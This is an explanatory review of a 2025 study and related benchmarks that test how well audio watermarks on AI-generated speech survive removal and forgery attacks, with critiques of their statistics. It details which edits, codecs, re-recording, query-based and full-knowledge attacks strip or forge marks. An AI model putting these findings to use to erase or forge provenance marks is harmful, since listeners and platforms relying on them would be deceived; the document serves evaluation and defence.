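# How robust are audio watermarks? The 2025 study by Wen and coauthors and its meaning for provenance

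## How audio watermarks work and what the 2025 study tested

An audio watermark is an inaudible signal hidden in a recording that matching software can detect or read. Engineers have built watermarks since the 1990s, mainly to protect copyright. Generative speech models have renewed interest in them, because a company that runs such a model can mark everything it produces and later check whether a suspicious recording came from the model. Information about where a recording came from and whether AI made it is called provenance. A watermark is useful only if it survives whatever happens to the recording afterwards, from ordinary MP3 compression to a deliberate removal attack.

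In a March 2025 paper, *SoK*, Wen, Innuganti and colleagues tested whether watermarks that their designers call robust can withstand a broad range of removal attacks. (SoK stands for "systematization of knowledge", a label for security papers that organise and test an existing field.) The five authors, at the University of Hawaii at Manoa and Michigan State University, ran nine schemes against 22 types of attack in 109 configurations, and no scheme withstood them all.

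The question was open because designers had mostly tested their own schemes, each against a short list of attacks. Chen, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *WavMark*, trained their scheme against ten kinds of edit and tested it on the same ten, where it misread about 0.5% of the hidden bits. They changed the speed by at most 10% in either direction. When San Roman, Fernandez and colleagues (2024), in *Proactive Detection of Voice Cloning with Localized Watermarking*, sped up recordings watermarked with WavMark by 25%, detection fell to chance. Their test was not neutral either, because they were presenting a rival scheme, AudioSeal.

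### Embedding, extraction and payload

Wen and colleagues treat a watermark as a pair of functions. The embedding function E takes a recording x and a payload w, the string of bits to hide, and returns a marked recording, E(x, w). The extraction function EXT takes a recording and returns an estimate of the payload. A removal attack A alters the marked recording before extraction, so EXT receives A(E(x, w)). The attack succeeds if EXT no longer recovers the payload and the recording still sounds good enough to use. Bit recovery accuracy is the share of payload bits that EXT gets right, and random guessing gives about 50%.

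"Zero-bit" watermarks carry no payload, so a detector can only tell whether the mark is present. "Multi-bit" watermarks carry a payload, such as an identifier of the model or the user. Detecting the mark is enough for a platform that wants to label AI-generated speech, but a company tracing a recording to one customer needs the payload. San Roman and colleagues expect robustness to rise as the payload shrinks, which is one reason to keep labeling and tracing separate.

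Software can also use a multi-bit scheme to detect whether a recording is marked, by comparing the bits it recovers with the bits it expects. San Roman and colleagues object that most designers of such schemes trained their decoders only on marked recordings. As a result, detection rates can be poor or overstated on a platform where most recordings are unmarked.

### How AudioSeal, WavMark and Timbre hide a mark

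AudioSeal, developed largely by Meta and the French institute Inria, works directly on the waveform, the list of sample values that make up a digital recording (16,000 per second here). A neural network called the generator takes the waveform s and computes a second waveform δ of the same length. The marked recording is their sum, s + δ. Another network, the detector, gives each sample a score between 0 and 1 that estimates whether the mark is present at that instant. To judge a whole recording, the software averages these scores and compares the result with a threshold, 0.5 by default. Because each sample has its own score, the detector can also locate a few seconds of AI-generated speech inside a longer genuine recording.

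San Roman and colleagues trained AudioSeal's generator and detector together. They first replaced random stretches of each marked clip with the original sound, silence or another clip, so that the detector learned where a mark starts and stops. They then applied an edit such as filtering, echo, noise or a change of speed, so that the generator learned to make marks that survive editing. The training objective also penalises marks that are loud relative to the speech at the same moment and in the same frequency band, because listeners miss a quiet sound underneath a louder one. An optional 16-bit payload enters in the middle of the generator and is read from 16 additional detector outputs. Because the detector has separate outputs for presence and payload, either can fail while the other still works.

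WavMark works on a spectrogram, a map of the frequencies in a recording at each moment, which software computes from the waveform with a short-time Fourier transform. Chen and colleagues divide the recording into one-second segments and hide 32 bits in each. They stretch the 32 bits to the length of the audio segment and apply the same transform, which gives a message map m₀ of the same size as the audio map a₀. The two maps then pass through eight blocks, each of which computes

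a₁ = a₀ + φ(m₀)

m₁ = m₀ · exp(σ(ρ(a₁))) + η(a₁)

Here φ, ρ and η are small neural networks, and σ squeezes its input into the range from 0 to 1. After the last block, the software discards the message map and turns the audio map back into sound.

This arrangement is designed to be invertible. Given a₁ and m₁, one can solve for m₀ = (m₁ − η(a₁)) · exp(−σ(ρ(a₁))) and then for a₀ = a₁ − φ(m₀). The decoder is thus the encoder run in reverse, with the same parameters. The reversal is inexact because the decoder receives only the audio, so random noise replaces the lost message map and training has to compensate.

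Decoding also depends on starting in the right place. Ten of WavMark's 32 bits form a fixed pattern, and the other 22 are the payload. The software tries decoding from points 0.05 seconds apart in the recording until the pattern appears. Chen and colleagues trained the decoder to tolerate starting-point errors of up to 0.1 seconds, but with an error of about 0.35 seconds its output is close to guessing. This makes WavMark sensitive in principle to desynchronisation, a shift in timing or pitch that leaves the detector searching for the watermark in the wrong place. The search is also slow, particularly on unmarked recordings, where every attempt fails. San Roman and colleagues measured AudioSeal's detector as 485 times faster on unmarked recordings.

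*Detecting Voice Cloning Attacks via Timbre Watermarking* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) describes Timbre, a watermark designed for cases where someone trains a voice-cloning model on a speaker's published recordings. The cloned speech is meant to carry the speaker's mark. Timbre splits the spectrogram into magnitude (how strong each frequency is) and phase (where each wave is in its cycle) and changes only the magnitude. One network turns a 10-bit payload into a pattern along the frequency axis. The software copies that pattern across every time step, and a second network blends the copies into the magnitudes. To read the mark, an extraction network computes watermark features for each time step, the software averages them over time, and a last layer converts the average into bits. Timbre doesn't need to search for the mark because every time step carries the same pattern, so cutting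 the recording short removes some copies without moving the rest.

During training, Timbre's designers also simulated voice cloning between embedding and extraction. The simulation evens out the volume, reduces the sound to the coarser spectrogram that speech synthesisers are trained on, and rebuilds a waveform without the original phase. The extraction network therefore learned to read marks that had already gone through much of the processing a cloning system applies to its training data, which affects how well Timbre's marks survive in regenerated speech.

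A 10-bit payload can distinguish 1,024 sources, and a 16-bit payload can distinguish 65,536. WavMark embeds 22 bits in each second of audio, enough to distinguish about four million.

### What the study covered

The remaining six schemes in the test are SilentCipher, RobustDNN, FSVC, Patchwork, Norm-Space and audiowmark. Wen and colleagues classify schemes by method and by the domain in which they change the signal. An engineer writes the rule for changing the signal in traditional schemes, while a neural network learns it in AI-based ones. The open-source tool audiowmark is traditional and hides bits by adjusting the relative strength of frequency bands. The domain can be time (the waveform), frequency (the spectrum) or a hybrid of both. AudioSeal is an AI-based scheme in the time domain, and Timbre is an AI-based scheme in the frequency domain. The domains given for WavMark and Norm-Space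 in the text of *SoK* differ from those in its summary table. WavMark's designers say it alters the spectrogram.

*SoK* surveys 22 watermarking schemes and tests nine of them against 22 types of attack. Its project page, which names no journal or conference for the study, has new results and a revised abstract that counts 25 schemes, but the measurements cover the same nine. The larger count matters for reading the abstract, because its negative verdict applies to "the surveyed watermarking schemes". The study has experimental evidence for nine of those and only an analysis of likely weaknesses for the rest.

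The attacks fall into three types. Digital edits change the file directly, through added noise, compression, filtering, cropping, or a shift in pitch or speed. In re-recording, a loudspeaker plays the clip and a microphone captures it from 0.5, 2.5 or 5 metres away. In the third type, an AI model regenerates the speech, either by voice conversion, which repeats the recording's words in a chosen voice, or by text-to-speech that imitates the speaker's voice. A configuration is one attack at one setting, such as MP3 compression at 8 kilobits per second. Some settings are extreme. The most severe crop removes 99% of the clip, leaving at most a tenth of a second of a ten-second recording. No scheme passed all 109 configurations, but because some are so extreme, that result is less informative than which configurations each scheme failed and how usable the sound still was.

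Wen and colleagues assume an attacker with no access to the embedder or the detector, who can alter a recording but can't check whether the watermark is gone. This is a fair model of someone who uploads a clip to a platform with a private detector, and of the many people who compress or trim recordings without thinking about watermarks. It excludes anyone who can download the detector, or submit clips to a detection service and see the results. The study therefore gives something like an upper limit on robustness, since a scheme that withstands this weak attacker may still fail against one with more access.

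The choice of recordings also limits what the study can show. The main speech test uses 2,000 clips from LJSpeech, a collection of recordings of one woman reading English prose aloud. Another 2,000 clips come from M4Singer, a collection of singing voices. Singing is a hard test for AudioSeal and Timbre, which were trained on speech, but the clips lack the instruments of full music, so the results are weak evidence of how well a watermark would protect a song. A separate benchmark, *A Comprehensive Real World Assessment of Audio Watermarking Algorithms*, covers music recordings and environmental sounds as well as speech, but tests only four schemes. The singing clips were also tested only against digital edits, as the project page reports re-recording and regeneration results only for LJSpeech.

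Two parts of the study are much smaller than these totals suggest. Wen and colleagues re-recorded five clips per scheme, so a 16-bit payload yields only 80 bits to score at each distance. They also tested 200 clips from LibriSpeech, a collection of English audiobook readings by many speakers, but with only six schemes and three edits (pitch shift, time stretch and cropping). These clips help check whether the results for those edits depend on a single reader's voice. The check is weaker for WavMark and Timbre because both were trained using LibriSpeech recordings.

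### AudioMarkBench and stronger attackers

*AudioMarkBench* (Liu, Guo and colleagues, 2024), an earlier benchmark, covers some of what this design leaves out. Liu and colleagues tested only AudioSeal, WavMark and Timbre, against 15 kinds of alteration, but they gave some attackers much more access to the watermarking systems. The benchmark appeared in the datasets and benchmarks track of NeurIPS 2024, a leading machine-learning conference.

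| | Wen and colleagues | Liu and colleagues (AudioMarkBench) |
|---|---|---|
| Schemes run | 9 | 3 |
| Attacks | 22 types, 109 configurations | 15 types |
| Attacker's access | None | None; queries to the detector; full knowledge of the model |
| Attacker's aim | Removal | Removal and forgery |
| Re-recording, voice conversion, text-to-speech | Yes | No |
| Recordings | 2,000 speech, 2,000 singing, 200 more speech | 20,000 clips from each of two speech collections |

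Wen and colleagues use "black-box" for an attacker with no access at all, whereas AudioMarkBench calls that attacker "no-box" and reserves "black-box" for one who can query the detector. Twelve of AudioMarkBench's 15 alterations are no-box, so they are comparable with the 2025 study.

Under those twelve edits, all three schemes held up well against filtering, echo and speed changes, but did badly against the compressor Opus and two neural codecs, EnCodec and SoundStream, which use neural networks to compress and rebuild sound. These often removed the watermark while the sound still scored 3 or more on ViSQOL, an automatic quality score from 1 to 5 that compares a recording with a reference. San Roman and colleagues had reported 98% detection for AudioSeal after EnCodec. Part of the gap may be because they chose the detection threshold that worked best on the edited clips, whereas AudioMarkBench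 set it beforehand on unedited ones. Only AudioMarkBench's procedure resembles the situation of a platform that doesn't know what has happened to a recording.

An attacker who can query the detector does better still. In one test, the attack software repeatedly submitted altered clips and used the detector's yes-or-no answers to make the alteration less audible. After 10,000 rounds, it had removed WavMark's mark at a ViSQOL quality score of about 4.5 and Timbre's at about 4. It also removed AudioSeal's at about 4 when detection relied on the payload bits, but quality stayed below 3 when detection relied on AudioSeal's separate presence score, even though the networks were the same. Wen and colleagues score bits, so their study may understate how well AudioSeal detects whether a mark is present.

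With full knowledge of the model, attackers removed every mark while keeping the audio at moderate to good quality. They could also forge marks on genuine recordings, which attackers with less access could rarely do without spoiling the sound. Liu and colleagues ran the query and full-knowledge tests on samples of 200 clips to limit computation, but the full-knowledge result was so uniform that the sample size matters little. San Roman and colleagues had reached a similar conclusion about their own scheme and advised keeping the detector's parameters secret. AudioMarkBench used publicly released code and models for all three schemes, so an attacker could have full knowledge of any of those versions that is deployed unchanged.

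In the larger and more varied set of voices, all three schemes lost the mark under added noise more often in women's voices than in men's, and detection also varied between the 25 languages tested. LJSpeech can't show these differences because it has only one woman speaking English, so the main speech figures in the 2025 study may be somewhat off for other speakers, in a direction that is hard to predict.

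## Reading the scores: digital edits and re-recording

### What a pass means

Wen and colleagues count a scheme as withstanding an attack if its bit recovery accuracy stays above 0.8. They apply this threshold to attacks that keep the recording's ViSQOL score at or above 4 (high quality) or 3 (moderate quality). Before any attack, watermarked speech scores between 4.6 and 5, depending on the scheme. The moderate-quality limit permits harsher attacks, so a scheme that passes only at high quality has withstood only mild ones.

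A pass doesn't guarantee a readable payload. The study's formal definition of robustness requires an accuracy close to 1, much stricter than the 0.8 pass mark. If a decoder gets each bit right 80% of the time, independently, it recovers a complete 10-bit payload from about 11% of clips and a complete 16-bit payload from about 3%. The same average can also come from very different patterns of error. Two schemes would both score 80% if one read 60% of clips perfectly and returned random bits for the rest, while the other misread a fifth of the bits in every clip. A company could trace most recordings with the first scheme but, without error correction, almost none with the second.

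The 80% figure causes a different problem if a platform uses it to judge a single clip, flagging the clip as marked when at least 80% of the recovered bits match the expected payload. An unmarked clip contains no payload, but some of its bits will match by luck. San Roman and colleagues give the standard formula for how often this leads to a false positive, an unmarked recording that the detector reports as marked. If each of k bits is random, the probability that at least τ of them match is

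FPR(τ) = [C(k, τ) + C(k, τ + 1) + … + C(k, k)] / 2ᵏ

where C(k, i) is the number of ways to choose i bits out of k. With Timbre's 10-bit payload, eight matching bits are enough, and 56 of the 1,024 possible readings qualify, or 5.5%. With 16 bits, 13 must match, and 697 of 65,536 readings do, or 1.1%. With 32 bits the rate falls to about 0.03%. The same bar is therefore lax for a short payload and fairly strict for a long one. Small choices matter too: if a score of exactly 80% doesn't count, Timbre needs nine matching bits and its rate drops to 1.1%.

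Even the lower false-positive rates are high for a large platform. San Roman and colleagues give the example of a service that processes a billion clips a day, where a rate of one in a thousand means a million wrong flags. Tracing increases the risk of a false match because the software compares each clip with many payloads. If 1,000 customers each had a random 16-bit payload, an unmarked clip would match about 11 of them at the 80% bar.

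Real decoders can also produce more false positives than the formula predicts, since their output on unmarked audio isn't always random. When San Roman and colleagues ran WavMark's decoder on 10,000 unmarked clips, its raw outputs centred on 0.38 instead of 0.5, so it leaned towards reading each bit as 0. A payload of mostly zeros would match far too often. For setting a threshold, measuring the false-positive rate on unmarked recordings is therefore more reliable than calculating it.

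RobustDNN is a more extreme case. Its payload is nominally 512 bits long, which should make a chance match at 80% practically impossible, but Chen and colleagues point out that its designers used only six different strings, so it can distinguish at most six sources. A decoder that picked one of the six at random would get every bit right a sixth of the time. If the other five strings each matched the correct one in half their positions, the decoder's average score would be about 58%. A RobustDNN score in the low sixties is therefore close to guessing. The small number of strings probably explains why RobustDNN still scores about 63% after Wen and colleagues remove 99% of the clip, and why they found it slightly prone to false positives on unmarked speech.

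### Pitch, timing and cutting

The table gives bit recovery accuracy on speech for three of the schemes, rounded from the figures on the study's project page.

| Edit | AudioSeal | WavMark | Timbre |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pitch raised by one semitone | 61% | 50% | 6% |
| Time stretch by a factor of 0.75 | 52% | 100% | 100% |
| Half the clip cut | 59% | 97% | 100% |
| Gaussian noise at 20 dB | 98% | 51% | 100% |
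| MP3 at 16 kilobits per second | 100% | 61% | 100% |
| Low-pass filter at 2,000 Hz | 100% | 50% | 84% |
| High-pass filter at 500 Hz | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Simulated room echo | 56% | 87% | 98% |

A pitch shift raises or lowers a voice without changing its duration. It was the only digital edit that made all nine schemes fail while the audio still scored above 4 on ViSQOL. According to Wen and colleagues, the schemes failed because the shift distorts the frequency patterns that carry the bits.

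A decoder that guesses gets half the bits right, so Timbre's score of 6% means that its decoder still responds to the mark but reads nearly every bit inverted. Timbre writes its payload as a pattern along the frequency axis, and a displaced pattern may resemble the opposite bits. If the inversion holds for every payload, a detector that also checked for the inverted payload could recognise some shifted clips, but it would also produce about twice as many false positives. It would still miss other clips, because average accuracy must pass through 50% somewhere between very small shifts, where Timbre reads the bits correctly, and a full semitone, where it inverts them.

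Wen and colleagues state that every scheme fell below 0.6 (60%) after a pitch shift. That ceiling is slightly too low, since their project page lists AudioSeal at 60.95% and RobustDNN at 63.88%, but the finding still holds. RobustDNN scores about the same with almost no audio left. AudioSeal's score is too far above 50% to be luck over 2,000 clips, but much too low to identify a source.

Time stretching changes a recording's duration but not its pitch. Timbre, WavMark and Patchwork all scored at least 97% after it, while the other six scored between about 50% and 66%, even when the timing changed by only about 10%. Wen and colleagues credit the three schemes' success to embedding the same mark repeatedly. WavMark's designers had also trained it on stretches of up to 10%.

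Pitch probably explains the difference between this result and WavMark's failure in the 25% speed-up test by San Roman and colleagues. An ordinary speed-up also raises the pitch, by almost four semitones at 25%, and WavMark fails at a shift of just one. The phrase "robust to speed changes" in a product description is therefore hard to interpret without knowing whether the test kept the pitch constant.

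Repetition only partly explains the cutting results. Timbre still scored 97% after Wen and colleagues removed 97% of each clip, leaving at most 0.3 seconds of a ten-second recording. WavMark needs one complete second of marked audio, and its score fell as expected, from 97% with half the clip removed to 84% with three-quarters removed and 56% with nine-tenths removed. Wen and colleagues group Patchwork with Timbre and WavMark as staying above 80%, but it scored only 78% with half the clip removed. They class audiowmark as sensitive, but it scored 90% on the same test.

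AudioSeal's payload failed after even the mildest cut. It scored 59% with a quarter of the clip gone and 56% with 97% gone, so a shortage of marked sound can't be the main reason. A more likely reason is that AudioSeal was trained on clips in which some stretches of sound had been replaced but the rest stayed in place, whereas a cut can shift everything that remains. The failure on mild time stretching is harder to explain, because training did include speed changes of up to 10%. But stretching at constant pitch rebuilds the waveform, which may damage AudioSeal's mark, a second waveform added to the original, in a way that faster playback doesn't.

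The six schemes tested on the smaller LibriSpeech sample gave similar results. Timbre wasn't tested on that sample, so its excellent scores on these edits come only from recordings of a single speaker.

### Filters, noise and compression

After a high-pass filter removed frequencies below 500 Hz, eight of the nine schemes scored above 95%, and only Norm-Space failed, at 74%. After a low-pass filter removed frequencies above 2,000 Hz, only AudioSeal, FSVC, Norm-Space and Timbre passed. Wen and colleagues conclude that many schemes rely on high frequencies. The results fit that conclusion, but the size of the effect depends on the cutoff. With a low-pass filter at 3,500 Hz, close to the upper limit of a traditional telephone line, all nine schemes passed.

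The high-pass result makes AudioSeal look more robust than it is, because its designers used the same 500 Hz setting in training. When San Roman and colleagues raised the filter to 1,500 Hz, the accuracy of presence detection fell to 61%. They argue that this matters less than a weakness to low-pass filtering would. AudioSeal places its mark where speech has most energy, usually at lower frequencies, and an attacker who removes those frequencies also damages the speech. In their test, speech scored 2.93 on PESQ, another automatic quality measure, after a 1,500 Hz filter removed the high frequencies, and 1.85 after one removed the low frequencies.

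Resampling a recording at 4,000 samples per second keeps only frequencies below 2,000 Hz, so it has much the same effect as the stronger low-pass filter, and most schemes scored about the same on both. The two attacks are separate configurations in the study's count of 109, but they are not independent evidence of weakness.

The type of noise mattered more than its level. WavMark scored 83% with background noise at 5 dB, where the speech has about three times the power of the noise, but 51% with Gaussian noise at 20 dB, where the speech has a hundred times the power. Gaussian noise is a steady hiss spread evenly across all frequencies, so it reaches the high bands where WavMark puts much of its mark, while everyday background noise is usually concentrated at lower frequencies.

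WavMark also shows how quickly a scheme can fail outside its training conditions. Chen and colleagues trained it with uniform noise at about 34.5 dB. It scored 97% with Gaussian noise at 30 dB but did no better than chance at 20 dB. They trained it on MP3 compression at 64 kilobits per second, and it failed at 16. AudioSeal, Timbre, FSVC and RobustDNN all scored at least 96% at 16 kilobits per second and at least 97% with noise at 20 dB. These four are the better candidates among the nine for a service that mainly expects compression and hiss, though RobustDNN has a tiny payload and tends to produce false positives. SilentCipher and audiowmark failed even with Gaussian noise at 30 dB.

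Timbre has the best overall record on speech. It scored at least 84% after every listed edit except the pitch shift, even with cuts of up to 97%. But on unaltered singing clips, Wen and colleagues recovered only about 65% of its bits, which already counts as a failure. WavMark, whose designers included music in its training data, scored almost 100% on singing after a time stretch. At 16 kilobits per second, FSVC scored 99% on speech and 50% on singing. A ranking of schemes based on speech therefore can't guide a choice for songs.

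### When the payload is lost but the mark is still there

All these scores measure only payload bits. Four of the nine schemes (AudioSeal, WavMark, SilentCipher and audiowmark) also have a separate indicator of whether a mark is present. On unaltered clips, this indicator was close to 1 for marked recordings and close to 0 for unmarked ones.

In AudioSeal, presence is easier to recover than the payload. Detecting the watermark takes only one yes-or-no answer, with evidence averaged over the whole clip, while reading the payload requires getting 16 bits right. San Roman and colleagues found that AudioSeal still separated marked from unmarked clips with 99% accuracy after a 25% speed-up, using the threshold that best suited the edited clips. Wen and colleagues found its payload unreadable after a much smaller time stretch. The contrast is more striking because an ordinary speed-up also raises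 the pitch, so the presence score apparently withstood a pitch change several times larger than the one-semitone shift that made the payload unreadable.

San Roman and colleagues also directly measured the gap between detecting a watermark and identifying its source. They marked clips with identifiers for different versions of a model, applied their usual edits and tried to identify the version behind each clip. With 10,000 candidates, AudioSeal picked the wrong version for about 12% of the clips it had flagged as marked. Those clips would have been correctly labeled "AI-generated" but attributed to the wrong version.

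WavMark's presence and payload are harder to separate because the same network reads both from the same second of audio. WavMark also searches the clip for a fixed pattern, which creates more chances for a false match. A ten-second clip has about 180 starting points, and ten random bits match a given pattern once in 1,024 tries on average. If the readings were independent, about one unmarked clip in six would contain an exact match. The readings overlap, so they aren't independent and the true rate will differ, but a search still needs a stricter test than a single reading.

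Timbre has no separate output for whether a watermark is present. Its designers, Liu and colleagues, detect a mark by checking whether bit recovery accuracy exceeds a threshold, so this method can't detect the mark once its payload is lost.

### Re-recording through the air

Re-recording adds room echo and background noise, and the equipment alters the balance of frequencies. Wen and colleagues tested its effect using a laptop's built-in speaker and microphone. WavMark recovered 97.5% of bits at 0.5 metres, 56.25% at 2.5 metres and 43.75% at 5 metres. Timbre recovered 100%, 88% and 64% at the same distances. Wen and colleagues conclude that re-recording removes most watermarks at any distance and all of them at long range.

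There were only five clips per scheme, so the percentages at each distance are based on 80 bits for WavMark, which Wen and colleagues list with a 16-bit payload, and 50 bits for Timbre. Random guessing would score about 39% to 61% on 80 bits in 95% of such tests, and about 36% to 64% on 50 bits. Bits from the same clip tend to fail together, so the real uncertainty is probably larger.

The scores still show that both schemes work at 0.5 metres. WavMark recovered 78 of 80 bits there with the laptop alone, 79 with a different microphone and all 80 with a different loudspeaker, while Timbre recovered every bit in all three set-ups. WavMark's drop in accuracy by 2.5 metres is also far too large to be chance. Timbre did clearly better than guessing at that distance, but its 44 correct bits out of 50 are compatible with a true accuracy from about 76% to 94%, so it may or may not pass the 80% mark.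 At 5 metres, its 32 correct bits out of 50 can't be confidently distinguished from guessing.

AudioSeal's scores at 0.5 metres ranged from 42.5% to 63.75% as the equipment changed. This spread illustrates the noise in the data and does not show that one microphone suits AudioSeal better. Testing nine schemes at five distance and equipment settings gives 45 scores, and two or three should fall outside the guessing range by chance. The digital tests give better evidence that echo harms AudioSeal's payload. When Wen and colleagues simulated a room's echo on all 2,000 speech clips, AudioSeal scored 56%. FSVC scored 92% on that simulation but only 55% when its clips were re-recorded at 0.5 metres, so simulating echo cannot replace testing in a real room.

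Patchwork recovered 62 of 80 bits after re-recording at 0.5 metres, well above chance though below the pass mark, so Wen and colleagues are not quite right that every scheme except WavMark and Timbre produced nearly random bits. They also report that changing the equipment made little difference, but add that most schemes had already failed in the default set-up and had little accuracy left to lose. The WavMark and Timbre results at 0.5 metres do support the claim for the two alternative devices tested.

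For re-recorded clips, the study measured presence as well as payload. WavMark's presence indicator was 100% in all three set-ups at 0.5 metres and 0% farther away, consistent with its payload results. AudioSeal's was below 0.3% at 0.5 metres, 1.25% at 2.5 metres and 4.36% at 5 metres. With only five clips, values this small can't be the share of clips detected, so they are presumably average scores. All are far below AudioSeal's default threshold of 50%, so the apparent improvement with distance has no practical value. AudioSeal's separate presence score withstood the 25% speed-up, but it did not withstand re-recording in this small test.

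## Speech regenerated by voice conversion and text-to-speech

A speech model reduces a recording to a compact description of the words and the voice, then builds a new waveform from that description, whereas digital edits and re-recording alter the existing waveform. The watermark survives only if the description captured it.

A watermark usually doesn't survive when a model regenerates the speech, because designers hide marks in detail that listeners won't miss. *Deep Audio Watermarks Are Shallow* (O'Reilly, Pardo and colleagues, 2025) reports that marks often have only a hundredth to a thousandth of the recording's power. A voice conversion model doesn't need such faint detail. Its last stage, the vocoder, turns the model's description of the speech back into a waveform and fills in plausible detail of its own.

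### What the 2025 study found

Wen and colleagues tested five voice conversion models and three text-to-speech models on the single-speaker LJSpeech recordings. They assumed that an attacker using voice conversion has a marked clip and an unmarked sample of the target voice, while an attacker using text-to-speech has only marked recordings. They ran most of the conversion models as released, but fine-tuned the conversion model RVC on unmarked speech and the text-to-speech models Tacotron2 and FastSpeech2 on marked speech. They had to fine-tune separate models for each watermark, 35 in all.

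Tacotron2 and FastSpeech2 produce only a coarse spectrogram, so the study ran each with three vocoders: Griffin-Lim (a fixed algorithm), a general-purpose HiFi-GAN network, and a HiFi-GAN fine-tuned on watermarked speech. The table gives the average quality of the regenerated speech and the share of payload bits recovered for two of the schemes.

| Regeneration model | Fine-tuned on | ViSQOL | Timbre | WavMark |
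|---|---|---|---|---|
| AdaIN-VC (conversion) | – | 3.82 | 65% | 51% |
| FragmentVC (conversion) | – | 3.02 | 56% | 50% |
| MediumVC (conversion) | – | 2.54 | 49% | 50% |
| YourTTS (conversion) | – | 3.96 | 60% | 50% |
| RVC (conversion) | Unmarked speech | 4.04 | 56% | 50% |
| YourTTS (text-to-speech) | – | 2.35 | 54% | 49% |
| Tacotron2, Griffin-Lim | Marked speech | 1.81 | 100% | 50% |
| Tacotron2, general HiFi-GAN | Marked speech | 2.69 | 91% | 50% |
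| Tacotron2, fine-tuned HiFi-GAN | Marked speech | 2.72 | 100% | 79% |
| FastSpeech2, Griffin-Lim | Marked speech | 1.82 | 100% | 50% |
| FastSpeech2, general HiFi-GAN | Marked speech | 2.71 | 92% | 51% |
| FastSpeech2, fine-tuned HiFi-GAN | Marked speech | 2.75 | 100% | 84% |

No scheme came close to the 80% pass mark after voice conversion. The highest scores were Timbre's 65% after AdaIN-VC and FSVC's 64% after MediumVC, and most of the others were within four points of 50%. Wen and colleagues tested AudioSeal on only three of the conversion models and on YourTTS text-to-speech, where it scored between 54% and 60%. They didn't test RobustDNN on regenerated speech, so their conclusion that all watermarks are susceptible is based on eight schemes, one of them only partly tested.

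These scores again cover only the payload, not whether a detector could still find AudioSeal's mark. Vocoder tests by O'Reilly and colleagues suggest that it usually couldn't. They passed marked speech through five neural vocoders without changing the voice, and set the detector to flag 1% of unmarked clips. It found AudioSeal's mark in at most 47% of marked clips, and in only 3% after HiFi-GAN. The mark is unlikely to survive better in a conversion system that ends in a similar vocoder.

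### When a cloned voice inherits the mark

Timbre is the main exception. When Wen and colleagues fine-tuned Tacotron2 or FastSpeech2 on Timbre-marked recordings, the models' new speech carried 91% to 100% of the payload bits. Timbre's pattern runs through the whole recording, so a model trained on marked speech can learn it as part of the voice. Timbre's training also included simulated voice cloning with Griffin-Lim, one of the vocoders the study tested.

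The mark survived only when a model was trained on marked speech. When YourTTS received a marked clip only as an example of the voice, Timbre's decoder recovered 54% of the bits from the resulting speech. Wen and colleagues also assumed that the attacker had no unmarked recordings of the speaker. They don't report what happens if someone trains a model on both marked and unmarked speech, which is likely for a speaker who starts marking recordings late.

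The detailed scores don't quite support the study's eleventh key finding, that only Timbre survives this kind of fine-tuning. WavMark appears to reach 83.5% with FastSpeech2 and a fine-tuned HiFi-GAN, which is above the study's passing threshold, although the paper's summary table lists the combination as a failure. (The project page gives seven unlabelled scores for this setting, and 83.5% belongs to WavMark if AudioSeal is the scheme left out, as the paper's table indicates.) WavMark scored about 50% with the other two vocoders, so HiFi-GAN probably learned the mark and added it to the new speech. The result has little value for tracing, since independent errors at that rate would leave a 16-bit payload intact in only about 6% of clips. But it shows that more than one stage of a speech system can inherit a mark. FSVC also kept a trace of its mark, scoring 67% to 70% with FastSpeech2 whichever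 vocoder was used.

Voice conversion can pass on a mark too. In a separate set of runs meant to add a watermark, Timbre's decoder recovered 93% of the bits after AdaIN-VC and 100% after RVC, while no other scheme exceeded 57%. Wen and colleagues don't describe these runs in detail, but the sample of the target voice probably carried the mark. If so, converting someone's unmarked speech into a Timbre-marked voice can produce a marked recording of words the voice's owner never said, which is the intended result when a speaker uses the mark to detect cloning.

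### How usable the regenerated speech is

Wen and colleagues conclude that regeneration doesn't significantly reduce quality. For digital edits, they had required a ViSQOL score of at least 3 or 4. For regenerated speech, they used a looser rule and counted a score as good if it was more than half the score of the marked speech before the attack. Marked speech averaged 4.87, so any score above about 2.43 passes.

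With a limit of 3 instead, four of the five conversion models pass and all seven text-to-speech settings fail. Three of those settings (YourTTS and both that use Griffin-Lim) miss even the looser limit. The PESQ results are worse, with only RVC scoring more than half the baseline. The evidence against watermarks is therefore strong for RVC but much weaker for text-to-speech. RVC passes the high-quality limit of 4 and left every scheme tested with it at 58% or lower.

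The low scores are poor evidence that the regenerated speech sounds bad. ViSQOL and PESQ compare a recording with a reference, and O'Reilly and colleagues avoided PESQ because such measures match human judgement poorly when a change disturbs the timing. A text-to-speech model sets its own timing, so it could produce clear speech and still score badly. The scores don't show that the speech sounds good, either. A listening test could settle the matter, but Wen and colleagues based their conclusion on automatic measures.

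Their third measure, speaker similarity, should depend less on timing. It is a cosine similarity between two lists of numbers that represent voices, so it can't exceed 1. Yet Wen and colleagues report 1.10 for Tacotron2 and 1.13 for FastSpeech2 with fine-tuned vocoders. Those two values must be wrong, and they belong to the text-to-speech settings with the best ViSQOL scores. The other ten values range from 0.67 to 0.93, which is plausible, but these errors are a reason to check the calculation before relying on them.

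### Does new speech count as removal?

Voice conversion fits the usual idea of a removal attack fairly well, because the words come from the marked recording. Self voice conversion, which targets the speaker's own voice, fits best because it is meant to keep both the words and the voice. Text-to-speech is harder to classify. Wen and colleagues gave YourTTS the text of the marked clip, so its output repeated the words but not the original delivery. They ran the fine-tuned models on different text and tested whether the resulting new recordings, which had never been marked, would contain a watermark.

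Whether a missing mark is a failure depends on the mark's purpose. A speaker who marks recordings to detect cloning needs the mark to appear in new speech, so a mark that isn't inherited has failed. A company that marks its model's output wants to show that its model produced the recording. If someone trains another model on that output and generates new speech, the company's mark should be absent, because an inherited mark would point to the wrong source. Timbre's success could therefore protect a speaker but mislead a company. A detector's report would need to distinguish "made by this model" from "made by a model trained on this model's speech", and the payload alone can't show which is true.

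### Neural codecs can erase marks without an attacker

Someone has to choose to use voice conversion, whereas calls and uploads could come to use neural codecs routinely to compress sound. O'Reilly and colleagues warn that a platform adopting a neural codec for its efficiency might remove watermarks by accident. *Investigating Codec-Internal Latent Audio Watermarking for Neural Codec Robustness* (2026) describes speech generators that also use a codec's compressed codes as an intermediate form of speech.

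Chen, Lai and colleagues, in *Latent-Mark*, write the process as

R(s) = D(Q(E(s)))

The encoder turns a recording into a sequence of numerical descriptions. The quantiser replaces each description with the nearest entry in a fixed list, and the decoder builds a waveform from those entries. If a watermark is too faint to change which entries are chosen, the decoder receives the same input with or without it, so the watermark is lost and averaging over a longer recording can't recover it.

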